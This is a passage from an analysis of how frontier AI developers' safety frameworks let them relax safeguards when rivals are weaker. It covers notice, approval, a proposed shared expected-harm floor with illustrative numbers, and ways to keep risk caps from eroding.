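When a relaxation expires, the developer will also find it hard to restore the safeguard if it no longer works. Engineers may have moved to other projects, and customers may have built products that the old filter would block. The developer can reduce this problem by keeping the filter running in the background, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Those records would also show how much the relaxation was letting through.

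A series of renewals with nearly identical wording is a sign that an exception's expiry date has failed. The second renewal should cite tests from the past six months. If it cites the same tests as the first, the exception is effectively permanent.

### Who finds out, and who has to agree

Notice is more useful before a change than after it. The naval powers of 1936 had to give three months' notice before exceeding their limits. Anthropic promises to publish a revised policy "prior to or on its effective date" and to record the differences in a change log, so the public might not learn of a change until the day it takes effect.

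The delay can be longer when a safeguard changes but the policy does not. Anthropic reports such changes in its Risk Reports, which appear every three to six months and may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the company relaxed a safeguard the day after one report's cutoff, the change might not be reported for about seven months. Anthropic also publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones, but weakening a filter on an existing model wouldn't trigger one.

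A notice can also be too vague to use. For example, "We have updated our safeguards to reflect the current environment" doesn't show how much the safeguards changed. The notice should give the old and new numbers, name the rival model and state when the relaxation ends. If some details might help attackers, the developer may reasonably share them only with outside testers, as long as it tells the public that it has left something out.

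Another weakness is that the staff who judge a rival's safeguards often work for executives who want to release. Requiring approval from people outside the product line addresses this. Anthropic requires approval by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but only when marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision, and the policy doesn't define a major role or specify who decides whether there was one. The policy also ties the approval to the Risk Report, which Anthropic doesn't publish with each new model, so a board could end up approving the reasons for a release that had already happened.

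A likely sign of failure is a report that discusses competitors for several pages but has only the usual approval from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Another is a framework that becomes vaguer about who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of several companies' policies, found the governance of risk less transparent in the third version of Google DeepMind's framework than in the second, which had named three councils that might review a decision.

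Even a well-placed board can approve every proposal to relax the rule, because directors see what management shows them and may own shares whose price depends on the release. If a board has approved ten relaxations and refused none, the proposals may all have been good, but an auditor would want to see what the directors asked and whether any proposal changed as a result.

### Learning from the best rival

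The measures described so far restrict how a developer can loosen its safeguards, but a rule that takes rivals into account can also require the developer to improve them. The only existing example among the clauses discussed here is Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguard, but only if the cost is similar or lower.

Measurement errors have the opposite effect on such a duty. If five equally safe rivals are judged with a 15% error, the safest-looking one appears to be at 0.83. A rule to match it would require developers to aim for an improvement that nobody had achieved. After ten rounds they would be aiming for about 0.15, and they would probably have stopped taking the duty seriously long before that. It is therefore as sensible to require strong evidence for tightening the rule as for loosening it, though tightening it by mistake costs money instead of safety.

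The condition about cost is easier to abuse, because almost any safeguard costs more to add to an existing product than it cost the rival who designed it in from the start. Secrecy is another obstacle, since a developer can't copy a filter it doesn't know about. The developer could keep a public list of rivals' safeguards that it has considered, with its decision and reason for each. If the duty has stopped working, the list will probably be empty, and the developer would need to explain that after a year in which rivals announced several new protections.

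### A floor shared by several developers

A developer can more easily keep to its own minimum standard if its rivals have the same one. Anterola and colleagues, who work at Brown University and the French AI safety center CeSIA, propose a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it, with any company free to set stricter thresholds for itself. They argue that incomparable thresholds encourage a race to the bottom, because a company can adopt a threshold that is weaker or harder to check and still claim to be as careful as its competitors.

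For misuse, their common unit is expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm per success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million. With an AI model's help they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the harm to $225 million. The model adds $125 million if anyone can use it through the developer's website or interface. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the developer releases it. If giving access only to vetted customers cut exposure to 0.4 of the public level, the model would add $50 million. If releasing the weights doubled exposure, it would add $250 million. (These numbers are invented to show the method.)

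Such a measure would let an outsider compare two developers who describe their thresholds in different words. It also subtracts a baseline from a world without AI, so a rival's release can't lower the result.

The method is closer to ready for some dangers than for others. In cybersecurity, a common floor seems feasible for OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold, which describe roughly the same harm, but OpenAI's Critical threshold has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Anterola and colleagues chose many of the values in their cyber calculation as illustrations and want to replace them with expert estimates and incident data. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number. For automated AI research, they use the observed pace of AI progress instead of expected harm, and their floor covers the language of all three companies.

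Developers and auditors could use a shared measure now, but no one could enforce the floor until an oversight body had the power to audit companies and impose consequences. Any developer can withdraw until a law binds them all.

A common minimum standard may also lead developers who exceeded it to weaken their safeguards. A company that had kept its risk at half the permitted level could loosen its safeguards and still truthfully say that it met the industry standard. If the stricter developers' reported risk rises to just under the shared limit within a year or two, those developers are treating the minimum as a target. To prevent this, each developer can keep its own stricter cap and report its results against both limits.

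### If the floor costs too much to keep

The main objection is that a developer wrote the rule and can rewrite it. If a rival takes customers with a less protected model and the floor prevents the developer from responding, the developer will change the floor. The Frontier Model Forum has the same worry about fixed standards, and Anthropic has already dropped its implied pause. On this view, a developer that adopts a flexible clause is at least honest about what it will do.

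But a rewrite is visible. It has a date, an old text and a new one, and somebody had to approve it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* could compare Google DeepMind's second and third versions line by line, and it lowered the company's score for how it defines acceptable risk because it found that the third version lets Google DeepMind justify releases by comparing risk with competitors'. The same revision removed the sentence that had made the company's protocols depend on other developers, so the public could see both the improvement and the retreat and argue about which mattered more.

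With a moving baseline, reviewers have nothing of this kind to compare. The wording of a framework that measures risk against "existing tools" could stay the same for ten rounds while the permitted risk rose from 1 to 2.6. This would happen without a new version, a board vote, or any need for the developer to explain itself.

Making a rewrite visible helps only if somebody can act on it. Employees may leave and customers may complain, but this may not reverse the rewrite. Anthropic's drew strong criticism and is still in force. An open rewrite can give rivals a better excuse than a quiet lapse would, because they can quote it. So the framework should also make rewriting slow. It could require 90 days between publishing a weaker rule and using it, and keep the old rule for any model that has already begun its safety tests. The developer could then still change its policy for the future, but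 not in order to release a particular model.

A developer can also choose a cap on risk that it is likely to keep. Suppose a cap of 1.1 has a 50% chance of lasting ten rounds, and risk ends at 2.6 if the developer abandons it. The expected risk is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.85. A looser cap of 1.5 with a 90% chance of lasting gives a lower expected risk, 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 1.61. The stricter cap would need about a two-in-three chance of lasting to match that.

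This argument is easy to misuse, because the people who estimate whether a strict cap could survive may want a looser one. They can also make a pessimistic estimate come true by giving up on the strict cap early. A board should therefore ask how much money and how many weeks the company would lose by keeping the strict cap, and have someone outside the company check the figures before it settles for the looser one.
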